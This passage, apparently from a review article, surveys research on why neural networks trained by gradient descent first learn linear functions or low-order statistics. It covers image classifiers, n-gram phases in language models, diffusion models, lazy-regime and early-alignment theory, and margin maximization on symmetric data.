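Networks passed both tests early in training, but after more training neither set fooled them. After 1,024 steps, a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the target class, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy on random images that preserved only the means peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on those that also preserved covariances. On some datasets, early networks classified images made of independent pixels more accurately than real ones. Most of the networks were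 trained with the AdamW optimizer, so Belrose and colleagues added one architecture trained with SGD to check that the results did not depend on the optimizer.

As training continued, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often below chance. The loss on them follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the network learns to use low-order statistics and rising as it starts to use cues that the artificial images lack or contradict. The effect was weak on MNIST, where images with the right means and covariances still look like digits, and stronger on more complex pictures.

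The rise doesn't mean that the network has lost what it learned first, because a network can retain the simple cue and still give more weight to the new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues measured retention on inputs like the training data, where old and new cues usually agree, whereas Belrose and colleagues created inputs on which they disagree.

The tests that change only the class means come closest to testing linearity. If a network computes w·x + b, its average output over a class depends only on the mean of that class, so changing the mean changes the average output by a predictable amount. An early linear phase would therefore make the network sensitive to the means, but a nonlinear network can also respond to them, so the early sensitivity doesn't establish that there is a linear phase.

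### Word patterns in language models

Belrose and colleagues also proved a theorem that extends the idea to text. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token can be written as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The average of an entry over many texts is then the frequency of that token. The product of the entry for "the" in one position and the entry for "dog" in the next is 1 only where the text reads "the dog", so its average is the frequency of that pair. Higher-order statistics are likewise the frequencies of longer token combinations.

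An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens or words, called a unigram for n = 1 and a bigram for n = 2. A unigram model predicts each word according to its overall frequency, whatever the context, so it is the constant solution for next-word prediction. A bigram model uses only the current word. Its scores are a linear function of that word's encoding, a list with a single 1, because multiplying a table of scores by this list picks out one row of the table. If the next word is the class, bigram frequencies also give the class means, since they measure how often each word comes before it. Longer patterns generally need a nonlinear function, because the effect of one word can depend on another.

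Learning unigrams, then bigrams, then longer patterns thus corresponds to learning a constant, then a linear function of the current word, then nonlinear functions. The correspondence is loose because any rule that depends on a single word is linear in this encoding, however arbitrary it is, and because a linear function can also add up contributions from many earlier words, which a bigram model can't do.

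Belrose and colleagues looked for the same order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public snapshots from throughout training. They generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured how well each snapshot predicted it. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for the unigram text and then for the bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, as it had in the image experiments, but here it later fell again. They attribute this later fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up the pattern of a text while reading it, because late snapshots predicted later parts of each sequence better. They describe this evidence as correlational.

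Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined natural sentences instead. They collected 1,418 snapshots of models with three architectures: transformers (which Pythia uses), Mamba and RWKV. For each snapshot, they compared the probabilities the model gave to words in context with those from n-gram models for n from 1 to 5. Agreement peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to five words. As agreement with longer patterns grew, agreement with shorter ones declined, and the decline was greater in larger models.

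When word frequency had its strongest effect during training, three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities: the word's frequency, its probability in a five-word pattern, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Later in training, they still explained at least half.

Michaelov and colleagues trained six models of each architecture on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. The order therefore isn't specific to transformers. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, though, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of text.

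Both studies of language models test whether predictions follow word patterns of increasing length. Neither compares a network with the best linear predictor, and how these patterns relate to linearity depends on how the words are encoded.

Transformers seem to retain bigram knowledge after the bigram phase. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained transformers for small sets of parameters that reproduce bigram predictions with all other parameters set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, which has a billion parameters, these subnetworks were best at reproducing bigrams around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions were closest to bigrams. They remained until the end of training, although by then it took more parameters to match bigrams equally well. Removing them badly damaged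 the model, so it still depended on them.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a call for more research on how models develop during training, cites Chang and Bergen's results as evidence that language models learn a bigram subnetwork early. But Chang and Bergen's search also found weaker bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, because choosing which parameters to keep is itself a form of training. Finding a subnetwork is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned bigrams. Better evidence is that the subnetworks improve during training and that removing them damages the model.

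### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to training images, then generates new images by removing noise step by step. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) trained such a model on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real images and on two artificial sets drawn from normal distributions. One set had the same mean as the real images, and the other had the same mean and covariance.

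For about the first 1,000 steps, the model removed noise equally well from real images and from the set with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on real images, which shows that it had begun to use higher-order statistics. The same happened with portraits of celebrities.

This result bears more directly on linearity than the classification experiments do. If the model's noise estimate were a linear function of the noisy image plus a constant, its average squared error would depend only on the mean and covariance of the images, so it would be the same on both sets. Equal losses don't prove that the model was linear, since the errors of a nonlinear denoiser can also happen to match. A direct test would compare the model's outputs with those of the best linear denoiser.

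Bardone and colleagues also proved how far apart the two stages can be in a denoiser with a single nonlinear neuron. Their artificial data have d dimensions and are pure noise except in two directions. The data vary more in the first direction than elsewhere, which can be detected from the covariance. In the second, the variance is the same as in the noise but the distribution has a different shape, which can be detected only from fourth-order statistics. The neuron needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to find the first direction, but at least on the order of d³ to find the second on its own.

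The gap arises because a random starting direction is almost at right angles to both. Its overlap with either is about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. The signal that pulls the neuron toward the first direction is proportional to this overlap, and the signal toward the second is proportional to the cube of the overlap, which is one millionth. However, if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, the neuron can also learn the second with a number of examples proportional to d, which removes most of the delay.

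### Does the order come from the data?

Natural data may explain the order of learning as well as the length of the delay. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns are common because of nature or the way people collect data. On this view, gradient descent would learn a complicated pattern first if it were frequent enough, because it has no built-in bias toward linear functions or low-order statistics. They do not test this hypothesis.

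Natural text can't be used to settle the question, because a word pair can never be more common than either of its words (every "the dog" contains a "the"), so frequency and simplicity always go together to some extent. Rubruck and colleagues' results with separated digits support the objection in one case, because changing only the data removed the constant phase from networks without bias terms.

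The theorem of Bardone and colleagues is evidence against this objection. In their data, every example has a component in each of the two special directions, so the two patterns are equally frequent. Frequency therefore can't explain why the neuron needs far more examples to find one than the other. But the theorem covers one artificial dataset and a very small model, while the objection is about large networks trained on natural data.

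An experiment to separate the explanations would have to vary frequency and simplicity independently. Each input could contain a simple cue and a complex one. The simple cue would be a single entry a that equals the label in a fraction p of the examples and is a random sign in the rest. The complex cue would be two entries b and c, each +1 or −1, whose product bc equals the label in a fraction q of the examples and is a random sign in the rest. In both classes, b and c are each +1 half the time, so their class means are the same and no linear rule can use them.

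With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the simple cue (the single entry) would allow 60% accuracy on its own, and the complex cue (the product) 90%. Researchers would train the same network from the same starting weights for many values of p and q, and test it throughout training on inputs where only one cue is informative. If frequency determines the order, the network should learn the complex cue first whenever q is clearly larger than p. If the training method favors simple cues, the network should learn the simple cue first even when it is rarer.

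The single-neuron calculation supports the second outcome at the very start of training, since the average push on the weight of a is proportional to p, while the average push on the weights of b and c is zero however large q is. But a small p makes the linear cue slow to learn, so the network could still learn a frequent product first. The ratio of q to p at which the order reverses would measure how strongly a given network and training method are biased toward the linear cue.

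## Why does gradient descent begin with a linear function?

Two theories derive a linear start from the equations of training, each for a different kind of network. In wide networks near the lazy regime, the neurons' weight vectors barely change direction, and the network starts out linear because high-dimensional inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. In networks with small initialization, the weight vectors change direction a great deal, and the network starts out linear if the data make them all turn toward the same line.

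### Wide networks near the lazy regime

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on squared error gives, early in training, almost the same outputs as a linear model trained on the same examples. The network's incoming weights start as standard normal random numbers, and its neurons come in pairs whose initial outputs cancel, so the network's output is exactly zero before training.

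The proof compares two kernels. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the n training examples and y the list of labels. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes u by about

−(η/n) Θ(u − y),

where Θ is a table with n rows and n columns. Its entry Θ_ij measures how much a step that corrects the output on example j also changes the output on example i. This table is the neural tangent kernel, evaluated on the training data. A linear model follows the same equation with a table of its own, whose entries are proportional to x_i·x_j. If both models start at zero and their tables nearly agree, their outputs stay close.

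When only the incoming weights change, the network's table is

Θ_ij = (x_i·x_j / d) × (average over neurons of φ′(w_k·x_i/√d) φ′(w_k·x_j/√d)),

where φ′ is the slope of the activation. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, so the average is the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. If this fraction were the same for every pair of inputs, the table would be an exact multiple of x_i·x_j, as in a linear model.

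For random neurons, the fraction active on both of two inputs depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 1/2 for inputs in the same direction, 1/4 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs. When inputs are random and have many dimensions, almost all pairs are nearly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair is about 2 degrees away from a right angle, and between 24.5% and 25.5% of the neurons are active on both inputs. The bend in the activation therefore has almost the same effect on every pair, and the network learns like a linear model.

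Two differences remain. The small deviations from 1/4 add roughly the same constant to every entry, which is equivalent to a bias term in the linear model. The diagonal entries are also too large, because an input is at angle zero to itself, so the fraction there is 1/2. This excess lets the network correct one training example without affecting the others, as in memorization. It is negligible when n is much larger than d, because corrections shared by many examples are then far stronger.

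### Conditions and duration

The theorem of Hu and colleagues has several conditions on the inputs but hardly any on the labels. The inputs must average to zero, and their variation must not be concentrated in a few directions. After a suitable linear transformation, their coordinates must be independent and have no heavy tails. A standard normal distribution meets all these conditions. The labels only have to lie between −1 and 1, so they could be random noise. The activation can be ReLU, Leaky ReLU or any of the usual smooth functions.

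The number of examples must be at least of order d^(1+s), where s is a fixed number between 0 and 1/4. The required width has the same order when only the incoming weights change, but it rises to d^(2+s) when both layers change. With d = 100 and s = 0.1, and ignoring unknown constants, this is about 160 neurons in the first case and 16,000 in the second. Unlike many results on the lazy regime, this one doesn't require the width to exceed the number of examples.

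The agreement lasts for c·d·log(d)/η steps, where c is a constant. If the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, the part of the error that a linear model can remove shrinks roughly like e^(−ηt/d) after t steps. By the end of the period, this factor is roughly d^(−c), so the linear model has nearly reached its best fit. The theorem therefore covers the entire linear phase on such data. After that, the network can leave the lazy regime.

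The average squared difference between the two models' outputs is small both on the training examples and on new inputs from the same distribution. The models may disagree elsewhere, just as Nakkiran and colleagues found a curved boundary in regions without data.

The theorem is weak for inputs of moderate dimension. The proof bounds the typical difference in outputs by a multiple of log(d)/d^s. At d = 50, this ratio is about 1.5 even with s = 1/4, which is larger than the labels. We can only find out by experiment whether the two models agree at this size.

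### The length of the input

When the outgoing weights also change, the linear model needs one more feature, which depends on the input's length ‖x‖. For ReLU, the average activation of the random neurons is about 0.4·‖x‖/√d, so raising all the outgoing weights by the same amount raises the network's output in proportion to ‖x‖. Because ‖x‖ is not a linear function of x, a classifier that uses it can have a curved boundary.

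In high dimensions, the extra feature usually acts almost like a constant. For standard normal inputs with d = 1,000, ‖x‖/√d typically differs from 1 by only about 2%. The feature matters when the labels depend on the input's length. Hu and colleagues tested this with labels equal to ‖x‖/√d + ReLU(a·x), where a is a fixed direction. The test loss of a linear model followed that of a ReLU network much more closely when the linear model included the length feature.

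### How well the linear model fits in practice

Most of their experiments used the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, as the activation. It is symmetric about the origin, so the length feature vanishes and the predicted model is exactly linear. In one experiment, the inputs had 50 dimensions, the network had 256 neurons, and a small nonlinear network supplied the labels. For the first 1,000 steps, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses and indistinguishable outputs on individual test examples. The linear model then stopped improving while the network continued to learn. The difference in outputs shrank when the researchers raised the dimension from 4 to 128, as the theorem predicts.

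Hu and colleagues also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. They divided the test error into the part that a linear function of the pixels could remove and the rest. Both networks at first reduced only the first part, and began to reduce the rest after about 1,000 steps.

On full-size images, the fully connected network still agreed well with the linear model, but the convolutional network did so for a shorter time. Both networks agreed well with the linear model on MNIST. Photographs are a hard case for this theory because neighbouring pixels have similar values, so much of the variation lies in a few directions. For convolutional networks, the proof covers only the starting kernel of an infinitely wide network with one convolutional layer, random ±1 inputs and filters somewhat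 longer than √d.

### Each neuron on its own

Small initialization leads to linear functions in a different way. Lyu and colleagues begin with the logistic loss near zero output, where

ln(1 + e^(−q)) ≈ ln 2 − q/2.

At q = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.6431 and the true value is 0.6444. Replacing q with y_i f(x_i) and averaging over the examples gives

L ≈ ln 2 − (1/2n) Σ y_i f(x_i).

The network's output is a sum over neurons, f(x) = Σ a_k φ(w_k·x), so the loss is also a sum over neurons:

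L ≈ ln 2 − Σ a_k G(w_k), where G(w) = (1/2n) Σ y_i φ(w·x_i).

G(w) is half the average product of the label and the activation, so it measures how well a neuron with incoming weights w matches the labels. Under gradient flow, each neuron follows

dw_k/dt ≈ a_k ∇G(w_k) and da_k/dt ≈ G(w_k).

No other neuron appears in these equations. Neurons normally influence one another through the network's output, which affects the errors they are all trained on. While the output is negligible, those errors depend only on the labels.

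The starting weights have to be small enough for the neurons to finish turning before the network makes noticeable progress on the loss. In the equations, if a neuron's weights are all ten times smaller, its rates of change are also ten times smaller, so it takes the same time to turn through a given angle. But it takes longer to grow large enough to affect the output.

### Power iteration on symmetric data

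On a symmetric dataset, G is linear even though φ isn't. An example x with label +1 and its partner −x with label −1 together contribute φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x), which equals (1 + α)(w·x) for Leaky ReLU. This is the identity that turns two opposite neurons into a linear function, applied here to pairs of examples. Adding up all the pairs gives

G(w) = w·v, with v = ((1 + α)/4) μ and μ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

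Lyu and colleagues write the factor as (1 + α)/2, but their own sum over pairs gives (1 + α)/4. The difference affects only the speed of learning.

The vector μ is the average of the inputs after reversing the sign of every negative example. Let λ₀ be the length of v, and let b be the part of a neuron's incoming weights that points along μ. Then

db/dt ≈ λ₀ a and da/dt ≈ λ₀ b,

while the parts of the incoming weights at right angles to μ don't change. Adding the two equations shows that a + b grows like e^(λ₀t), and subtracting them shows that a − b shrinks like e^(−λ₀t). If a + b is positive at the start, the neuron turns toward μ and its outgoing weight becomes positive. If a + b is negative, the neuron turns toward −μ and its outgoing weight becomes negative.

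This process is a continuous form of power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's top eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix makes the vector's component along this direction outgrow the others. Here the matrix acts on a neuron's weights (w, a), and its top eigenvalue λ₀ is the growth rate along that direction.

Suppose λ₀ = 1, and a neuron starts with a, b and the sideways part of w all equal to 0.0001. After 4.6 units of time, a and b have grown to 0.01, but the sideways part is still 0.0001. The neuron now points within 0.6 degrees of μ, yet it adds only about 0.0001 to the output for an input of length 1. At this rate, a and b would reach 1 after 9.2 units from the start, which is the natural logarithm of 10,000. The approximation fails somewhat earlier, when the output is no longer negligible. Starting with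 values ten times smaller would add only 2.3 units.

Lyu and colleagues make this rigorous by following the neurons only up to a small size r. If the starting weights are at most of order r³, then when a neuron reaches size r, its deviation from its predicted value is also of order r³. The relative error is then of order r², or about 1% for r = 0.1.

Once every neuron points along μ or −μ, the network's output depends only on μ·x. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane μ·x = 0 if there are neurons in both directions or the activation is Leaky ReLU. The output itself is linear only if the two groups of neurons are equally strong, because otherwise its slope changes at the boundary.

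Alignment produces a linear classifier, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose the points (1, 5) and (1, −1) have label +1, and (−1, −5) and (−1, 1) have label −1. The max-margin linear separator is w* = (1, 0), with a margin of 1. But μ = (1, 2), and μ·(1, −1) = −1, so a classifier based on μ gets two of the four points wrong. Any tendency toward the largest margin can therefore emerge only later in training.

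### Early alignment on other data

*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) introduced the function G and described early alignment for datasets in general. Without symmetry, G is usually linear only among directions w that activate the same examples, and its slope changes whenever w starts to activate a different set. Neurons with positive outgoing weights turn toward local maxima of G on the unit sphere, and those with negative outgoing weights turn toward local minima.

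The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the width of the network. If there is only one pair of opposite directions, the early classifier is linear, but with more directions it may not be. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) report in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that there are only one or two directions in most cases where researchers have analysed training from start to finish. They mention an exception with four, in a task that no linear classifier can solve.

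Alignment thus explains why networks learn simple functions, of which linear ones are a special case. Maennel and colleagues trained a network with 200 neurons to pass through five points that alternate between the heights 1 and 0. With larger starting weights, the curve wound between the points. With small ones, the network usually joined the points with straight lines, forming a zigzag, which is simple but not linear. During training, the kinks of the individual neurons first clustered while the loss stayed almost constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

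Maennel and colleagues argued that as the scale of the initial weights approaches zero, the trained network approaches one of finitely many functions, which depend only on the data. Boursier and Flammarion describe the paper's arguments as heuristic and limited to infinitely small initialization, so the paper doesn't specify how small the initial weights must be or how closely the neurons line up. Lyu and colleagues also call the proof "not entirely rigorous" and object that the paper doesn't clearly define simplicity.

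The limit can also be misleading about real training. Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, every label is positive, and the network has bias terms. Neurons then have only one direction to turn toward, so in the limit a network of any width acts like a single neuron, which generally can't fit the data. Maennel and colleagues point out that with realistic small weights, the initial phase ends sooner, so some neurons still point elsewhere and can help fit the data later.

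Boursier and Flammarion gave a proof for starting weights of a definite size, covering ReLU and Leaky ReLU networks under gradient flow with squared or logistic loss. If the starting scale λ is below a threshold set mainly by the data, neurons line up with the predicted directions within a time proportional to ln(1/λ), while their weights remain small. For example, if λ is one millionth and below the threshold, the theorem can be used to show that the outgoing weights grow at most a thousandfold during alignment.

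The threshold doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the result also applies to infinitely wide networks. The result requires data without special coincidences and a function G without saddle points, and it excludes a small fraction of neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way. ReLU neurons that are inactive on every example have no gradient, so they stop changing and no longer affect training.

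### Alignment under SGD

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* proves that alignment also comes before fitting when SGD uses one random example at each step. The task is regression with normally distributed inputs and a linear target function with direction θ. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on squared error.

Neurons align for the same reason as with symmetric data. A normal distribution produces x and −x equally often, and their targets have opposite signs. A ReLU neuron is active on exactly one of the two, and either one pushes it in the same direction. The average push therefore points along θ or −θ, depending on the sign of the outgoing weight but not on the neuron's current orientation. As before, the sum of the outgoing weight and the component of the incoming weights along θ (with signs chosen to agree) grows, while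 their difference shrinks.

SGD adds noise, because a single example may push a neuron the wrong way. The proof groups many consecutive steps into blocks long enough for the noise to average out but short enough for the weights to change little, which requires a very small learning rate. The proof then shows that the neurons stay aligned while their weights grow and the network fits the target, even though a network with four or more neurons could also fit it exactly with neurons that point in other directions.

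The theorem shows that the noise in SGD need not disrupt alignment. Because the target is linear, the theorem can't show a network learning a linear function first and a nonlinear one later.

### Alignment in deep networks

In networks with more than two layers, small weights take much longer to grow, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how the weights of deep networks move away from zero. With three layers, once the weights point in a suitable direction, the time this takes is inversely proportional to their initial size. Weights that start ten times smaller therefore take about ten times longer, whereas in a two-layer network they take only a fixed amount of extra time.

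Bantzis and colleagues proved that, in the direction in which the weights can grow fastest, the later layers are nearly rank one, so all the neurons in a layer respond to almost the same weighted sum of their inputs. The ReLU also has little effect in those layers. This resembles alignment in two-layer networks, but the first few layers can be more complicated. In one of their examples, the first layer has rank two and all the others have rank one. The first function that a deep ReLU network learns may therefore be nonlinear, even if most of its layers act almost linearly.

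The theorem describes the fastest direction but doesn't prove that gradient flow finds it. Its bounds are also loose. One limits the share of a layer's total squared weight that lies outside the rank-one part. If the data-dependent constant equals 1, this bound guarantees a share below 10% only beyond layer 6,500.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then proceeds in stages, and that the network passes more independent quantities through its narrowest layers over time. The number of these quantities could be the measure of complexity that Nakkiran and colleagues left unspecified in their conjecture.

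### Which explanation fits the measured networks?

The table compares the theorem for wide networks near the lazy regime with the analysis of small initialization on symmetric data.

| | Near the lazy regime | Small initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Ordinary size, arranged to give zero output | Close to zero |
| Movement of neurons | Directions barely change | Neurons turn toward μ or −μ |
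| Source of linearity | Inputs nearly at right angles | Symmetry of the data |
| Labels | Any values between −1 and 1 | Linearly separable classes |
| Width | At least about d^(1+s) or d^(2+s) | At least two neurons |
| Loss | Squared error | Logistic loss |
| Linear model learned early | Follows linear regression to nearly its best fit | Direction of μ |

Nakkiran and colleagues used starting weights of ordinary size, so the theory of small initialization does not apply to their experiments. The experiments are closer to the setting that Hu and colleagues studied, but the theorem for that setting does not cover convolutional networks or photographs, and its linear model failed soonest for convolutional networks on full-size photographs.

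The artificial task of Nakkiran and colleagues fits the theorem better, since its 100-dimensional normal inputs meet the condition on the data. Even there, the linear classifier explained only 0.74 of the network's information about the label at the end of the linear phase. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network had an extra layer and the guarantee is weak at d = 100.

Neither theory has been shown to explain the linear phase in ordinary networks. Researchers could help decide between them by measuring how far each neuron turns before the network outperforms the best linear classifier. Small turns would support the explanation based on nearly perpendicular inputs, whereas neurons gathering around a single line would support early alignment.

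## When does the trained network stay linear to the end?

Both explanations of why the network starts out linear cover only early training. A separate theorem covers the end of training but does not determine which of several classifiers the network reaches. For symmetric data, Lyu and colleagues proved that the network reaches a linear one.

### The late-phase theorem

Suppose gradient flow trains a homogeneous network on n examples with the logistic loss, and at some moment the average loss falls below (ln 2)/n. Every example is then classified correctly, because a single misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, which would make the average at least (ln 2)/n. Lyu and Li proved that the loss then goes to zero while the weights grow without limit, and that if the direction of the weights converges, it converges to a KKT-margin direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) later showed that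 the direction always converges.

KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who formulated the first-order conditions for optimization under constraints. Maximizing the normalized margin amounts to finding the shortest list of weights θ for which every correct-side output q_i(θ) = y_i f(x_i) is at least 1. At a KKT point of this problem,

θ = Σ λ_i ∇q_i(θ), with every λ_i ≥ 0,

and λ_i is zero for any example whose output exceeds 1. Only the examples with the smallest output therefore determine the weights. To first order, no small change can shorten θ without pushing one of those outputs below 1.

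For a plain linear classifier, only w* meets these conditions, because the problem is convex. A network's problem is not convex, so a direction can meet the conditions and still have a poor margin.

### KKT directions with poor margins

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two ReLU neurons and two points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labeled +1. One neuron starts active on both points, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other starts active on neither. The inactive neuron never changes, while the active one grows and turns toward (0, 1), where its output is the same on both points.

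To give both points an output of 1, this neuron needs incoming weights (0, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2. The squared norm is then 8 and the normalized margin is 0.125. Two neurons that each point at one of the examples would need a squared norm of only 3.88, for a normalized margin of 0.258, so gradient flow ends with less than half the possible margin. If the points are (1, 1/40) and (−1, 1/40), it ends with about a twentieth of the possible margin, and Vardi and colleagues note that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

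The direction that gradient flow finds is not even a local maximum of the margin. The active neuron could tilt slightly toward one point and become shorter, while the idle neuron made up the lost output at the other point. The KKT conditions do not rule out this direction because they are first-order, and the idle neuron contributes the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, which is second-order near zero.

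This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that poor directions are common. If the starting weights point in random directions, a two-neuron network starts in the required way only about 0.6% of the time. Vardi and colleagues also proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the direction is at least a local maximum if no neuron in the limiting network receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

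Symmetric data have poor KKT directions too. A single Leaky ReLU neuron along w*, with all other neurons at zero, meets the KKT conditions. With α = 1/2, as in the earlier three-point example, its normalized margin is only two thirds that of an opposite pair. Lyu and colleagues add that some KKT directions on symmetric data have complicated, nonlinear boundaries. Finding where gradient flow ends therefore requires following it from the start.

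### On symmetric data, the best network is linear

Lyu and colleagues first identified the network with the largest normalized margin. Take any two-layer Leaky ReLU network f, and replace each neuron (w_k, a_k) with two weaker ones, (w_k, a_k)/√2 and (−w_k, −a_k)/√2. The squared norm stays the same, and the new network computes

g(x) = ½[f(x) − f(−x)] = ((1 + α)/2) Σ a_k (w_k·x),

which is linear in the input.

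On a symmetric dataset, the correct-side output of g on an example x with label y is

y g(x) = ½[y f(x) + (−y) f(−x)],

the average of f's correct-side outputs on x and its partner −x. An average is never below the smaller of its two terms, so the replacement can't reduce the margin.

This doubles the number of neurons, but two are enough to represent any linear function. The smallest squared norm of any weights that produce the function β·x is 4‖β‖/(1 + α), so the normalized margin is largest when β points along w*, the direction with the largest ordinary margin. Its value is then (1 + α)/4 times the margin of w*.

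A nonlinear network can't match this value. Matching it requires every neuron to point along w* or −w*. If the neurons in one direction were stronger overall, the outputs would be smaller on one class than on the other, and the smaller outputs would determine the margin. The two directions must therefore have equal strength, which makes the output linear.

### How gradient flow reaches the best network

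Lyu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that on separable, symmetric data, gradient flow from small enough random weights converges to this network with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the number of neurons. The theorem also requires that no training example is exactly at right angles to μ, the label-weighted average of the inputs, and that gradient flow has only one possible path from certain aligned starting points, despite the kink in the activation. The required starting scale depends on the data and the random draw, and the theorem doesn't give a value for it.

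The probability comes from early alignment, in which each neuron turns toward μ or −μ with equal probability. The proof requires at least one neuron in each group. All m neurons end up in the same group with probability 2 × 2^(−m), which is 1/2 for two neurons and about 0.2% for ten. When all the outgoing weights have the same sign, the network cannot achieve the largest margin.

After alignment, the neurons in each group differ only in size. Two neurons of sizes 3 and 4 together contribute 9 + 16 = 25 units to the output, the same as one neuron of size 5. They also grow in proportion to their sizes, so they remain equivalent to a single neuron. A network of any width therefore behaves almost like one with two neurons, one with a positive outgoing weight a₁ and one with a negative a₂.

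Such a two-neuron network always has a straight boundary, even if the neurons are not exactly opposite. Its output is zero where a₁φ(w₁·x) = |a₂|φ(w₂·x). Positive factors can move inside φ, and Leaky ReLU never takes the same value twice, so this equation is equivalent to a₁(w₁·x) = |a₂|(w₂·x), which describes a hyperplane.

Training evens out any difference in strength between the two neurons. If the positive neuron is stronger, the network gives the positive examples larger outputs, so most of the remaining loss comes from the negative examples. The negative neuron responds to these with slope 1 and the positive neuron with slope α, so the negative neuron grows faster and catches up. Lyu and colleagues proved that the two neurons converge to equal strength and to the directions w* and −w*.

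### Why the order of limits matters

The comparison with two neurons is accurate at any fixed time after alignment if the starting weights are small enough. It therefore covers the case where the starting scale goes to zero first and training time then goes to infinity. Actual training follows the opposite order, because the starting scale is fixed while training continues.

The two orders can give different answers. Suppose a network deviates from its two-neuron counterpart by ε·e^t, where ε is the starting scale and t is time. At any fixed t, the deviation goes to zero as ε does, but for any fixed ε > 0, it grows without bound as t increases.

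To rule this out, Lyu and colleagues proved a result for every homogeneous network with logistic loss. Once the weights are large and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the normalized margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin as that maximum. They choose a time when the two-neuron network is well inside this region, then a starting scale small enough that the wide network is also inside it then. After that time, the wide network no longer has to stay close to the two-neuron network.

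### An example in which the boundary turns

Let (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5) have label +1, and let their negatives, (−1, 0) and (−0.25, −0.5), have label −1. The label-weighted average is μ = (0.625, 0.25), which points 22 degrees above the first axis. The max-margin linear separator gives both positive points the same output, so w* is parallel to (2, 3), at 56 degrees. The boundary must therefore turn by about 34 degrees after early alignment.

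The unequal outputs cause the turn. When the outputs are near zero, all examples pull equally hard, and their combined pull is along μ. But a classifier along μ gives (1, 0) more than twice the output of (0.25, 0.5), so the loss on (1, 0) shrinks sooner. If the network still pointed along μ when the outputs reached 2.8 and 1.25, the logistic loss would weight the two points by 0.057 and 0.22 respectively, and their combined pull would be at about 45 degrees.

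The direction settles when (0.25, 0.5) pulls about twelve times as hard as (1, 0), because (1, 0) + 12 × (0.25, 0.5) = (4, 6), which is parallel to w*. For large outputs, a twelvefold difference in pull means the outputs differ by only ln 12, or about 2.5. As both outputs grow without limit, this gap becomes negligible relative to them, and the ratio of the two points' distances from the boundary approaches 1.

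During the turn, the ordinary margin rises from 0.42 to 0.55. For an equal and opposite pair of neurons with α = 1/2, the normalized margin rises from 0.157 to 0.208, the largest value any network can reach on these data.

The network is a linear classifier throughout training, but its decision boundary changes. If new inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the early and final classifiers would disagree on 19% of them.

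### When the data leave fewer possible endings

Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, had already studied Leaky ReLU networks on separable data, without assuming symmetry. They proved that if the neurons' weights converge to two clusters, the decision boundary is approximately linear. The two-neuron calculation above shows why.

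Sarussi and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to a linear classifier if, from some time on, all neurons contribute to the output with the same sign on each training example. Lyu and colleagues object that there is no explanation in advance for why this should happen. Their proof replaces the assumption with conditions on the data and the starting weights. It also covers training of both layers, whereas Sarussi and colleagues keep the outgoing weights fixed.

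Phuong and Lampert (2021) instead restricted the data to orthogonally separable datasets, in which the inner product of any two inputs is positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't. Any single positive example could therefore serve as the weights of a perfect linear classifier. As Lyu and colleagues point out, every KKT-margin direction on such data has the largest margin, so the late-phase theorem alone establishes the final margin.

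Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended this analysis and described the final network. From small starting weights, neurons with positive outgoing weights turn toward the average positive example, and those with negative outgoing weights turn toward the average negative one. Any other neurons become inactive on all the data. Each group then responds only to its own class, so the network trains like two linear networks, and each group converges to the max-margin direction of its class.

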